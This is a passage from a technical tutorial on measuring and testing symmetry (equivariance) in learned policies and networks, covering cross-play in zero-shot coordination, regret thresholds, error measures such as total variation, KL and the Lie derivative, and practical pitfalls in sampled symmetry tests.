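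Researchers measure this problem with *cross-play*, in which they train several teams separately and then mix their members. If the mixed teams score much lower than the original ones, the teams have learned arbitrary conventions.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate a remedy with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. If they pick the same lever, they earn the amount marked on it. Nine levers are marked 1 and the tenth is marked 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine and earn 1. But two agents trained separately, each settled on one of the nine, match only one time in nine and average 0.11.

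Other-Play changes the training objective. Write J(π¹, π²) for the expected return when the players use policies π¹ and π². Self-play maximises this directly, while Other-Play maximises

average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where φ runs over the symmetries of the task, here all reorderings of the nine equal levers. The policy φ(π²) is the partner's strategy with the levers relabelled. If both players have settled on the first lever, the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the objective is 1/9. No relabelling moves the tenth lever, so choosing it gives 0.9. Other-Play therefore picks the one lever that self-play would never choose. To train this way, Hu and colleagues give each player its own random relabelling in every game.

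They tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour or rank. Renaming the five colours leaves the game unchanged, which gives 120 symmetries. The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, starting from a strong self-play algorithm:

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
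|---|---|---|
| Self-play algorithm | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra task (predicting which cards are playable) | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores hardly differ, so a tester who looked only at them would miss the problem. In one badly matched pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read the hint as "play your second card". In a small trial with 20 members of a board game club, people averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

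In *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) enforce the symmetry in the network instead. They run the network on several recoloured copies of a game history, map the outputs back to the original colours and average them. Averaging over only 10 of the 120 recolourings raised the cross-play score of Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents from 15.32 to 16.48. Averaging would not have changed an equivariant network, so Other-Play training had left those agents somewhat asymmetric. Plain self-play agents improved only from 2.52 to 3.61. If a policy behaves very differently for each colour, averaging mostly makes it more random, which does not help a partner.

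Two good equivariant policies can fail when paired with each other. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a two-round game in which two players each choose one of two levers per round, gaining 1 point if they match and losing 1 if they don't. Players who don't know each other must choose at random in the first round. If they happen to match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either convention respects the symmetry, is optimal under Other-Play and averages 0.5 points per game. If one player repeats and the other switches, they average −0.5, because each first-round match leads to a mismatch. A fixed rule for choosing between such policies solves the game, but the researchers object that it brings back the arbitrary agreement Other-Play was meant to avoid.

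One response is to use a larger group. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) looks for relabellings of actions and observations that turn the best self-play policies into other equally good ones, even if the relabellings change the rules of the task. In Hanabi, a standard algorithm had a cross-play score of 4.02. Other-Play raised it to 8.61 with all 120 colour symmetries and to 21.64 with 11 learned relabellings. The results were less encouraging in the kitchen game Overcooked V2, where cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8 but self-play fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between the two scores therefore shrank mostly because self-play got worse. The two-lever game also remains unsolved, since no relabelling turns "repeat" into "switch".

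Forkel and colleagues found that a much simpler change can be enough. Many training algorithms include a bonus for randomness, and the entropy coefficient sets its size. In two-player Hanabi, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 and acting greedily after training increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 and barely changed the self-play score (24.51 to 24.48). They also prove that, under idealised training, a large enough bonus always leads to the same equivariant policy. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

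A tester with only one trained team can pair one member with a relabelled copy of the other to estimate how much the team's conventions lower the score with a partner that doesn't share them. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues count the symmetry as broken if this pair scores lower than the original team. The test would not reveal a clash between "repeat" and "switch". Detecting that requires separately trained teams, though they can probably share the same training code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained Other-Play agents for Yokai with 11 variants of the training code. Pairs from the same variant averaged 4.89 points and pairs from different variants 4.85, but this evidence comes from one game and one method.

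Whether an asymmetric convention is a fault depends on which partners the policy will have. Always swerving right is harmless if all the robots in a warehouse come from one training run, but dangerous if they will meet robots from another company.

### When to flag a mismatch

What matters in all these cases is how much reward the mismatch loses. The regret of an action is

ρ(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a).

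The tester runs the policy in *s* and *gs*, which gives actions *a* and *b*, and maps *b* back to the original frame as *b*′ = *g*⁻¹*b*. Because the optimal values are invariant, *b*′ has the same regret in *s* as *b* has in *gs*, so the tester can compare both actions in *s*. When *a* and *b*′ differ, the tester should flag the pair only if at least one action's regret is above a threshold τ.

Consider a car that swerves right whatever the position of the post. Its choice in the mirrored scene maps back to a left swerve. With τ = 0.1, the same habit leads to three different results:

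| Position of the post | Return for right | Return for left | Larger regret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ahead | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | Self-symmetric |
| Slightly left of centre | −1.00 | −1.04 | 0.04 | Near-tied |
| Well left of centre | −0.50 | −3.00 | 2.50 | Flagged |

If both actions have a large and similar regret, the policy plays badly in both states, and making it symmetric would not help much. The difference between the two regrets is a better measure of how much the asymmetry itself hurts performance.

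A policy's total expected loss is the discounted sum of its regrets along the way, so mismatches with regrets below the threshold τ can together cause a loss of up to τ/(1−γ). Suppose a robot in front of the middle of a wall can reach its goal around either end, and earns a reward of 1 on arrival. Its policy steps left at the middle and right everywhere else, so it goes back and forth forever. With γ = 0.99, no step has a regret above 1 − γ² = 0.0199. With a threshold of 0.02, the tester would label every mismatch a near-tie, although the robot never arrives. To keep the combined loss below 0.1, the tester needs a threshold of 0.001.

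The rule requires an estimate of the optimal values. For small tasks, value iteration can compute them. In larger ones, the tester can restart a simulator from s, try each of the two actions, and continue with the best policy available. A learned value function may be asymmetric, but since the true values are invariant, the tester can average its estimates over all transformed copies of a state and action. If the policy will work with strangers, its partners in these simulations should be relabelled copies or agents from other training runs, because measuring regret with its own teammates would hide any failure to coordinate with strangers.

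The tester should report self-symmetric and near-tied states separately from flagged ones, so that readers who prefer a different threshold can reclassify the near-ties. For self-symmetric states, the report should always include the regret of the chosen action, because a bad action can have zero mismatch, as when the car steers straight into the post.

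## Choosing a measure of asymmetry

Regret is often impossible to estimate on large tasks, so most tests instead report an equivariance error, the distance between a policy's output on a transformed input and the transformed version of its output on the original input. Several measures of this error are in use, and they can give opposite rankings of the same two policies.

The cart-pole policy pushes right with probability 0.80 in state s, so symmetry requires it to push right with probability 0.20 in the mirrored state gs. Suppose the probability in gs is 0.35 instead. The policy then pushes left in gs with probability 0.65, which maps back to pushing right with probability 0.65 in the original frame, compared with 0.80 for a symmetric policy.

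### Errors in the action

When a policy outputs numbers such as velocities or steering angles, the simplest measure is the distance between the action it takes and the action that symmetry requires:

e(s, g) = ‖π(gs) − gπ(s)‖.

The tester averages this distance over states and transformations, or takes the largest value. Both have the units of the action. The mean can hide a rare fault. A gripper that is 20 centimetres off in one state out of 100 and exact in the rest has a mean error of 2 millimetres, the same as a gripper that is always 2 millimetres off. The maximum differs between the two, but it can rise and never fall as the tester adds states, so maxima from tests of different sizes aren't comparable.

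The maximum error also limits how much symmetrizing a policy can change its return, under an assumption about how return depends on actions. In *PRISM*, an analysis of mirror symmetry in simulated robots, van der Knaap, Qian and colleagues (2026) assume that two policies' returns differ by at most a constant L_R times the largest difference between their actions in any state. Under a mirror symmetry, a policy differs from its group average, (π(s) + gπ(gs))/2, by half the mirror error. If the largest error is e_max, replacing the policy with its average therefore changes the return by at most L_R·e_max/2. However, L_R has no useful value in some tasks. If a car only just clears a post, for example, a tiny change in steering can cause a crash and so a large change in return.

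When an action has several components, a measure of asymmetry needs a rule for combining their errors. Van der Knaap and colleagues add up the absolute errors and square the total. An error of 0.1 on each of 12 joints then counts as much as an error of 1.2 on a single joint, whereas the Euclidean distances are 0.35 and 1.2. Mixed units are also a problem, because in a plain distance for the robot arm over the table, 0.02 metres of movement and 0.02 radians of twist count equally. Dividing each component by its permitted range helps, but the two horizontal directions must share one divisor. Otherwise, the size of an error would change when the scene turns.

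Dividing by the typical size of an action gives an error without units:

relative error = mean ‖π(gs) − gπ(s)‖ / mean ‖π(s)‖.

Dividing the mean error by the mean size of the commanded motion is safer than averaging each state's ratio of error to motion. With averaged ratios, a nearly stationary robot that commands a 1 millimetre motion and errs by 2 millimetres would contribute an error of 200%.

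The division exposes policies whose error is small only because they hardly act. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a network that predicts the energy, forces and stress in a group of atoms. Early in training, the network's stress predictions were close to zero, and zero trivially satisfies any rotation rule. The equivariance error rose as the network began to learn.

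A policy can also take large actions that hardly depend on the state. To allow for this, *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues) divides by the average distance between a network's internal representations of different inputs. The choice of distance can reverse a comparison. In their experiments on image classifiers, networks with built-in rotation symmetry had more invariant representations than ordinary networks by Euclidean distance, but less invariant ones by cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors.

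### Errors in the probabilities

For a policy that chooses from a list of actions, the rate of changed decisions is the easiest measure to explain. It is the share of pairs (s, g) in which the most likely action in gs is not the transformed version of the most likely action in s. The cart-pole policy's most likely action is right in s (probability 0.80) and left in gs (0.65). Left is the transformed version of right, so this pair does not count as a changed decision.

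Total variation does register the shift:

TV = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π(ga|gs)| = ½(|0.80 − 0.65| + |0.20 − 0.35|) = 0.15.

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest amount by which the probability of any set of actions differs between the two states. The policy's expected regrets in s and gs differ by at most TV times the gap between the best and worst actions' optimal values. If a push in the wrong direction reduces reward by 2 units and TV is 0.15, the expected regrets are 0.40 and 0.70, and their difference of 0.30 equals the bound, 0.15 × 2.

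The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities by their ratio:

KL = Σₐ π(a|s) ln[π(a|s)/π(ga|gs)] = 0.80 ln(0.80/0.65) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.35) ≈ 0.054.

KL is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Swapping the two states gives 0.061 nats, so a report has to state the direction. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, prefer KL to a distance between logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but a distance between logits would count it as an error.

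KL gives more weight than total variation to rare actions. Suppose an emergency stop has probability 0.01 in one state and 0.0001 in its mirror image. Then total variation is 0.01 and KL is 0.036 nats. A shift from 0.505 to 0.495 in a two-way choice has the same total variation, but its KL is only 0.0002 nats. If the policy never stops in the mirrored state, KL is infinite. Kvinge and colleagues instead calculate the KL divergence of each output from the group average, then take the mean. This is always finite because the group average gives positive probability to every action that any of the outputs does. For the cart-pole pair, it is 0.014 nats.

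All these measures become misleading when a policy ignores its input. Compare the policy above with a barely trained one that pushes right with probability 0.51 in every state:

| Measure | 0.80 in s, 0.35 in gs | 0.51 in both |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.054 | 0.0008 |
| Most likely action changes | No | Yes |

The barely trained policy seems far more symmetric by total variation and KL, but if it always takes its most likely action, it pushes every cart to the right. Kvinge and colleagues also found that untrained image classifiers made far more invariant predictions than trained ones, as measured by KL, probably because an untrained network barely responds to its input.

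Continuous actions cause other difficulties. Total variation ignores how far apart two actions are. For a deterministic policy, it is 1 whether the two steering angles, after mapping back, are 10 and 11 degrees or 10 and −10 degrees. For two Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, KL is the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ². A 1-centimetre difference between the means therefore gives a KL of 0.005 nats when σ is 10 centimetres and 0.5 nats when σ is 1 centimetre. If a policy's exploration noise shrinks during training, KL can rise a hundredfold while the mean actions stay the same.

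### Differences in value and return

An equivariant policy in a symmetric task has the same expected return from s as from gs, so a tester can also measure asymmetry as the difference between the two returns, in units of reward. One version that takes little compute uses the critic, a network that many training algorithms use to estimate the policy's value. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) tracks the mean absolute difference between the critic's estimates for a visited state and its mirror image. This difference may come from asymmetry in the critic rather than in the policy.

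A difference in value also does little to show where the fault lies, because a state's value depends on everything that happens afterwards. Chang and colleagues mapped |V\*(s) − V\*(gs)|/|V\*(s)| across a grid world whose obstacles break the symmetry. The differences were large where the obstacles overlapped their rotated images, and they spread to the surrounding cells. An asymmetric action would also cause differences in the values of surrounding cells. This relative difference also becomes unstable when values are close to zero.

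Running the policy from both states and comparing the returns removes the need for a critic. Mittal and colleagues gave their robots equivalent versions of each task and reported the largest difference in total return between versions. Training on mirrored or rotated copies of the robots' experience reduced this difference and raised the average return. The measure shows how much asymmetry lowers the return, but it can miss an asymmetry that has not yet lowered it. For example, a cart-pole policy that wobbles only on the left but keeps the pole up for 500 steps earns the maximum return from both sides.

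Results can also be equal but poor. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) built equivariant networks that predict how a scene will change. In a three-dimensional task, the prediction error was the same at every orientation, including those missing from the training data, but it was still 43% of the error from predicting no change.

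### How much of the loss comes from asymmetry

None of these measures separates asymmetry from other mistakes. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, give a way to do this when the correct outputs are known. Their method compares each output with the group average

μ(s) = average over g of g⁻¹π(gs),

which is (0.80 + 0.65)/2 = 0.725 for the cart-pole policy. The equivariance error is the variance of the mapped-back outputs around this average,

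L_equiv = (1/D) × average over s and g of ‖g⁻¹π(gs) − μ(s)‖²,

where D is the number of output components. It is zero exactly when the policy is equivariant.

Now let y be the target for state s, for example an expert's action, and let L be the mean squared error of all the mapped-back outputs. Each error g⁻¹π(gs) − y is the sum of g⁻¹π(gs) − μ(s) and μ(s) − y. Squaring the sum produces the two squares and a cross term. The deviations from μ(s) average to zero over the group, so the cross term vanishes and

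L = L_mean + L_equiv,

where L_mean is the squared error of the group average. If the expert pushes right with probability 0.90 in s, the numbers are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | ((0.80 − 0.90)² + (0.65 − 0.90)²)/2 | 0.03625 |
| Loss of the group average | (0.725 − 0.90)² | 0.030625 |
| Equivariance error | ((0.80 − 0.725)² + (0.65 − 0.725)²)/2 | 0.005625 |

Asymmetry accounts for 15.5% of the loss (0.005625/0.03625). Replacing the policy with its group average would remove exactly this part. The rest comes from pushing right too rarely on both sides.

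The split requires a symmetric test set, in which a transformed state is as likely as the original and has the transformed target. It also requires a loss that does not change when output and target are transformed together. When the group is too large to enumerate, the tester can estimate the average from randomly drawn transformations. Shen and colleagues found that five to ten rotations were enough for their networks. A variance computed from N random draws must be multiplied by N/(N − 1), but the mirror example needs no correction because it covers the whole group.

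For other convex losses, Shen and colleagues define the equivariance error as L − L_mean. The share of the loss due to asymmetry then depends on which loss is used. For cart-pole, it is 8.5% with the KL divergence from the expert's probabilities to the policy's, but 2.0% with cross-entropy, which also includes the expert's randomness, which no policy can remove.

The percentage also depends on the policy's other errors. If the mapped-back outputs were 0.95 and 0.80, total variation would still be 0.15 and the equivariance error 0.005625. But the group average would be close to the target, so asymmetry would make up 90% of the loss. The percentage can therefore rise during training because the other errors are shrinking.

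Some papers instead report the square root of the variance, which Domina and colleagues compare with the model's unsquared error. On that scale, the cart-pole policy has an equivariance error of 0.075 and a root-mean-square error of 0.190, so the ratio is 39% rather than 15.5%.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better policy. Suppose expert drivers who face a post straight ahead swerve 15 degrees left or right equally often, and a policy always swerves 15 degrees right. The policy's mean squared loss is 450, half of it from asymmetry. Its group average has a loss of 225, but it steers straight into the post.

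### Continuous transformations and the Lie derivative

For rotations and other continuous transformations, a tester can also measure how fast the error grows as the transformation moves away from "do nothing". Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, introduced this approach for neural networks. If g_t is a rotation by the angle t, the Lie derivative of a network f at input x is

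ℒf(x) = d/dt [g_t⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0.

The tester rotates the input slightly, rotates the output back, and divides the change in output by the angle. The local equivariance error is the squared length of the resulting vector, averaged over the data and divided by the number of output components.

For a gripper command, the Lie derivative is in metres per radian. If its length never exceeds 0.002 metres per radian at any angle during a quarter turn (1.57 radians), the mapped-back command changes by at most 3.1 millimetres over the turn. Checking only the original orientation gives no such limit. The method does not apply to mirroring or reordering a list, because these changes cannot be made arbitrarily small.

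The Lie derivative's main advantage is that it divides the error among a network's layers. If a layer f follows the earlier layers h, the chain rule gives

ℒ(f∘h)(x) = (ℒf)(h(x)) + J_f (ℒh)(x),

where the matrix J_f contains the derivatives of f at h(x). The term (ℒf)(h(x)) is the error that f introduces, and J_f(ℒh)(x) is the earlier layers' error after f has amplified or damped it. Repeating the step yields one contribution per layer. The contributions can cancel, so a large one does not always mean that removing it would help.

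Gruver and colleagues traced much of the equivariance error in image classifiers to aliasing. When a layer samples an image too coarsely, fine stripes turn into broad ones, which move the wrong distance when the image shifts. Tests that shift images by whole pixels can miss this error.

Across 410 classifiers, the more accurate models tended to have smaller translation errors. Convolutional networks, which are meant to respect translations by design, did no better than equally accurate vision transformers, which are not. More data, larger models and better training reduced the error more than an architectural fix for aliasing did. The errors were larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on unfamiliar medical images.

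### What networks learn from data

Shen and colleagues later tracked equivariance error during training in three networks without built-in rotation symmetry: EScAIP, which predicts forces on atoms, Proteína, which generates protein structures, and VoxMol, which removes noise from three-dimensional images of molecules. The error fell to at most 2% of the held-out loss within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. Model size and the amount of data had little effect on this early drop. They suggest that rotation symmetry is easier to learn than the main task because its part of the loss responds more evenly to changes in the network's parameters.

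The percentages did not always stay low. VoxMol's rose to between 5% and 10% by 50,000 steps, because its other errors kept falling while its equivariance error levelled off. Proteína's ended at up to about 6%, depending on how noisy its input was. EScAIP's rose from 0.1% to 0.3% after the early drop but usually ended below 0.1%. But when EScAIP had only 500 or 5,000 training examples, its equivariance error kept growing, apparently because of overfitting.

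Symmetry is harder to learn for some outputs than for others. In the network that Domina and colleagues studied, the median ratio of equivariance error to model error was 10% for energies, 31% for forces and 26% for stresses. Squaring these ratios gives about 1%, 10% and 7%, roughly comparable to the shares of squared loss above. They then trained the network on a quantity that stays the same under rotation but changes sign under reflection. For about 120 passes through the data, neither its accuracy nor its symmetry improved, and then both improved steeply. On a target with very fine angular detail, the network never got beyond predicting zero, but its equivariance error still fell.

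Santos-Escriche and colleagues compared how easily small transformers, the type of network behind language models, learn different symmetries. They trained the networks to classify shapes made of points and varied the number of transformed copies of each shape in the training data. Shifts, rotations and changes of scale were easiest to learn individually. Combinations were harder, and transformations that distort angles were hardest. Networks trained only on rotations below 90 degrees remained largely invariant between 90 and 180 degrees. Networks generalized less well to shifts beyond the training range.

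None of these networks is a policy, and there is good reason to doubt that the results carry over. Proteína, VoxMol and the transformers were trained on transformed copies of their examples with correctly transformed targets. A policy trained by reinforcement learning collects its own data, so one that starts to favour its left side collects less data that would teach it to use its right. Several actions may also earn the same reward, in which case nothing pushes the policy to choose matching actions in symmetric situations. Shen and colleagues caution that symmetries other than rotation may be easier or harder to learn, and none of these experiments tests swapping a robot's legs or reordering a menu.

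In Wang's small-scale experiments, an ordinary network was trained on data that covered only some orientations. In a two-dimensional task, its prediction error was 12.7 times as high at the worst unseen orientation as at the familiar ones. Training on rotated copies from the whole group reduced such ratios to between 1.06 and 1.46 across several tasks.

The training objective also affects which states a network represents similarly. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares two networks that differed only in their output layers and were trained to solve the same maze. One used DQN, which learns the value of each action, and the other used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. DQN's internal representations were similar for states related by the maze's symmetry, while PPO's were similar for states with the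 same best action. Cart-pole and the video game Pong gave the same pattern. Two agents can therefore solve the same task without learning the same symmetries. PPO policies don't necessarily act less symmetrically, though, because mirrored carts need opposite pushes, and representing them differently helps a policy choose the right one. A tester should therefore measure the actions of the particular policy.

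### Matching the measure to the decision

| What the tester needs to decide | Suitable measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether users will get different choices from a policy that always takes its most likely action | Rate of changed decisions | Total variation, to identify near-ties |
| Whether a policy that samples its actions favours one side | Total variation | How much total variation unrelated states show |
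| Whether a rare, dangerous action is likelier on one side | KL divergence in both directions | The action's probability on each side |
| Whether a motor command is ever badly wrong | Maximum action error, by component | Number and source of the states |
| Which of two robots with different action scales is more symmetric | Relative action error | How much each robot's actions vary between states |
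| Whether averaging would make a policy imitate an expert more closely | Share of loss from asymmetry | The total loss and its type |
| Whether asymmetry reduces performance in use | Difference in return | The returns themselves |
| Which layer causes an error under rotation | Lie derivative by layer | Action error at large angles |

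## Running a sampled test

A sampled test applies the chosen measure to a limited number of states and uses the results to estimate how the policy behaves on the rest. The code is short, and most of the work is transforming the input correctly and choosing a sample that can justify the estimate.

### The procedure

1. Draw a state and record everything the policy receives in it.
2. Choose the transformations to apply.
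3. Apply each transformation g to the whole input.
4. Query the policy on the original input and on every transformed one.
5. Map each answer back to the original frame with g⁻¹.
6. Measure the distance between each mapped-back answer and the original answer.
7. Combine these errors into one result for the orbit, such as the largest error.

```
repeat for n independent states:
    x = draw_input()        # pictures, body readings, history
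    z = draw_noise()        # the policy's random numbers
    a = policy(x, z)
    for each chosen g:
        b = policy(transform_input(g, x), transform_noise(g, z))
        error(g) = distance(map_back(g, b), a)
    save the largest error and the number of missing answers
summarise the n saved results
```

Step 7 counts each orbit once so that one fault isn't counted several times. Suppose a policy for a square board errs in only one of the eight versions of a position. If the tester draws one of the good versions and compares it with the other seven, one comparison fails, but if the tester draws the bad version, all seven fail. Counting the orbit once gives the same result whichever version is drawn. Fluri and colleagues did this when they tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, by recording the largest difference in evaluation among the versions of each position.

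### Where the states come from

Testing on states from the policy's own rollouts shows how it behaves in the states it visits. The transformed versions of those states may be ones it never reaches, and a violation there matters only if something else could put the policy in them. Deployment logs reflect real use, including users and sensors that a simulator leaves out, but contain few unusual situations. Sampling states uniformly includes unusual ones, but also many that never occur.

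A violation rate depends on the source of the sampled positions. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions without pawns, because such positions are rare in master games. In 0.09% of the orbits, Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). This rate applies to artificial positions, and the rate in real games could be quite different. A tester who samples from two sources should therefore report a separate rate for each.

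Some states should be removed from the sample because the symmetry fails in them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked language models to evaluate chess positions before and after a half turn of the board. They kept a pair only if the engine Stockfish rated both positions within 80 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) and gave them similar chances of winning. In 223 of their 500 pairs, the original position still allowed castling and the rotated one did not. Those pairs are only approximately equivalent, so a test on them should ignore small differences.

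Starting from a chosen state can also be difficult in practice, since most simulators set the starting state themselves. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source tool that wraps a simulator so that the tester can set the starting state, alter observations and log each run.

### Which transformations to try

For a small group, the tester should try every transformation. In the board example, a tester who tried one random transformation per state would find the single bad version only a quarter of the time. A list of ten options has too many orderings to try them all, so the tester has to sample them at random.

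A test of a continuous group can use either a finite subgroup or random elements. Quarter turns are convenient because they map the pixel grid of a square image exactly onto itself. But a network designed around four directions may behave perfectly at those angles and badly at 30 degrees, which a test restricted to quarter turns would miss. Random sampling also tests the angles in between. In three dimensions, the samples must be uniform over all rotations, and drawing three angles uniformly does not achieve this.

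The number of random elements a tester needs depends on the summary statistic. Using only ten rotations, Shen and colleagues estimated that asymmetry accounted for 4% of one network's loss, with a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points. Estimating a maximum takes many more. In *Exact SO(3)-Equivariant Isotropic Kernels for Rotation-Robust Neural Dynamics*, Patel (2026) compared networks that predict fluid flow by drawing 1,000 rotations once and applying the same ones to every network, which keeps one network from looking worse just because it was tested on harder rotations.

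The average error over a set of rotations should leave out the rotation by zero, which changes nothing. *EquiVLA* (2026), which tests robot policies that act on camera pictures and written instructions, averages the error over eight rotations, including the rotation by zero. If the policy uses the same random numbers in the original and rotated runs, the rotation by zero has no error, so the average over the other seven would be a seventh higher.

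### Single decisions or whole rollouts

Comparing single decisions takes little compute and shows in which states the policy errs. Comparing rollouts shows how much those errors hurt performance. Small differences grow over a rollout, so the tester should compare returns or success rates rather than actions at a late step, such as step 200.

The two kinds of test can give different results. *EquiVLA* reports that, on 500 rotated recorded observations, its policy's average error was 27 times smaller than that of the standard model it was built on. When both policies were run in a simulator with the objects and the gripper turned by 10 degrees, the standard model's success rate fell from 83.4% to 25.0%, and the far more equivariant policy's fell from 98.0% to 54.4%. The paper attributes the drops to training scenes that covered few orientations and to the simulator's slanted camera, which makes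 turning the objects different from turning a stored picture.

Returns vary by chance from one rollout to the next, but running both conditions on the same random seeds can reduce the variance of the difference between them. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows that this helps if the two outcomes are positively correlated and has no effect if they are uncorrelated. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.8 between matched runs. The variance of the difference is then 40 instead of 200, so the tester needs a fifth as many rollouts for the same precision. In a symmetry test, the disturbances must also be transformed. If a seed produces a gust from the left in the original run, the mirrored run needs a gust from the right, which reusing the seed won't produce by itself.

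### Mistakes that fake a failure or a pass

Even a perfect policy fails if the tester leaves out part of the transformation. Besides pictures, a robot policy usually receives proprioception, meaning readings of the robot's own joints and gripper. *EquiVLA* rotated the overhead picture and the gripper's pose but not the wrist camera's picture, because that camera turns with the gripper. Rotating only the overhead picture would give the policy an impossible input, with the gripper in one place in the picture and another in the readings.

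Memory causes a similar problem because a recurrent network stores the past as a list of learned numbers, and there is no known rule for how mirroring should change them. The tester should clear this memory and replay the transformed history from the start. Leftover memory can also produce a false pass, for example when a language model receives both versions of a menu in the same conversation and repeats its earlier choice.

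Rotating a picture by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees blurs it slightly, because the new pixels fall between old ones. It also cuts off the corners. A 45-degree turn pushes 17% of a square picture out of the frame and leaves blank areas in its place. Shen and colleagues avoided blurring in their three-dimensional grids by using only 90-degree rotations. If other angles matter, the tester can turn the picture by 45 degrees and back, then measure how much the policy's action changes. The scene is the same, so any change comes from blurring and cropping. This test tends to overstate the blur because it resamples the picture twice. In a simulator, it is better to rotate the objects and render a new picture.

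Mixing reference frames produces large, regular errors. Swapping the colours in a chess position should turn an evaluation of +25 centipawns into −25, if both numbers measure White's advantage. Some engines instead report the advantage of the side to move, which is +25 both times, so a tester who expects the sign to change records an error of 50 centipawns. In robotics, the vertical coordinate of an image often increases downwards, so code for an anticlockwise turn may produce a clockwise one. Working out one example by hand catches most of these errors.

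Fixing the random seed is not always enough. Many robot policies, including those in *EquiVLA*, start from a random action and refine it step by step. *EquiVLA* proves that its action network is equivariant if this starting noise is rotated along with the input. If the seed is the same but the noise isn't rotated, both runs start from identical noise, and the test reports a false violation.

Reordering a menu can also change which option is sampled, even when the policy's probabilities stay the same. Suppose a policy gives billing, engineering and retention probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 in any order. Software often draws a number between 0 and 1, then adds up the probabilities in list order until the total passes that number. A draw of 0.75 selects engineering in the original order but billing in the reversed one. The tester should compare the probabilities themselves or attach a separate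 random number to each option.

Silently dropping missing answers can hide most of a failure. In the half-turn test by Hu and colleagues, the six language models often declared legal rotated positions illegal. Each model gave two ordinary scores for only 32 to 366 of the 500 pairs, so an average over those pairs left out the rest. Across all 500 pairs, each model's two scores were within 300 centipawns of each other in at most 10.6% of cases. If a policy answers one version and refuses the other, its behaviour has changed, so the pair is a violation. Pairs with two refusals belong in a separate count because they contain no decisions to compare.

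### Measuring the noise floor

Even with these mistakes removed, a test of a perfectly equivariant policy rarely gives exactly zero. The simplest way to measure the remaining noise is to query the policy twice on the same untransformed input, with fresh random numbers. When Fluri and colleagues tested the forecasts of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on reworded questions, they also asked the identical question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large inconsistencies.

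The repeat should cover the transformed input too. Take the earlier cart-pole policy, which pushes right with probability 0.80 in one state and, after mapping back, 0.65 in its mirror image. If the tester samples one action from each, they differ 41% of the time:

| Pair of sampled actions | Calculation | Share that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Original and mirrored | 0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65 | 41% |
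| Original, twice | 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 | 32% |
| Mirrored, twice | 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 | 45.5% |

The mirrored state's repeats differ more often than the symmetry pairs do, so a tester who used only those repeats as the baseline would see no asymmetry. The average of the two floors is 38.75%. The symmetry pairs differ 2.25 percentage points more often than that, which is the square of the difference in probability, 0.15². Comparing single samples is therefore a weak way to detect moderate asymmetries, and reading the probabilities directly is far better where the system allows it.

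Repeating a test also helps check whether its confidence intervals are wide enough. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked each of 40 model configurations the same questions twice. The two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. A much higher number would have meant that the intervals were too narrow. An unmodified model's scores also varied by up to 3 points between servers, so a tester should run both versions of an input on the same server.

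Repeats cannot reveal an error in the transformation code, because they do not use it. To find such an error, the tester runs the whole test on a network that is exactly equivariant by construction. *Equivariance Testing*, from the e3nn software library for building rotation-equivariant networks, describes a check that applies random transformations and reports the largest error in any output component. That error is usually near 10⁻⁷, about the precision of ordinary 32-bit numbers. Patel found average relative errors of 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ for two exactly equivariant networks, and 0.09 to about 0.52 for the networks without built-in symmetry. Rounding is too small to explain the larger errors. If an exactly equivariant network had shown an error of 0.05, the first thing to check would have been the test code.

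A reference network can't reveal a mistake that its designer and the tester share. If both wrongly treat angular velocity as an ordinary vector, the check still passes. A deliberately biased policy is a useful second control. Adding 1 degree to every steering angle of a mirror-equivariant policy should produce a mirror error of exactly 2 degrees, because the bias is toward the same side in the original and mirrored scenes.

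### How many states

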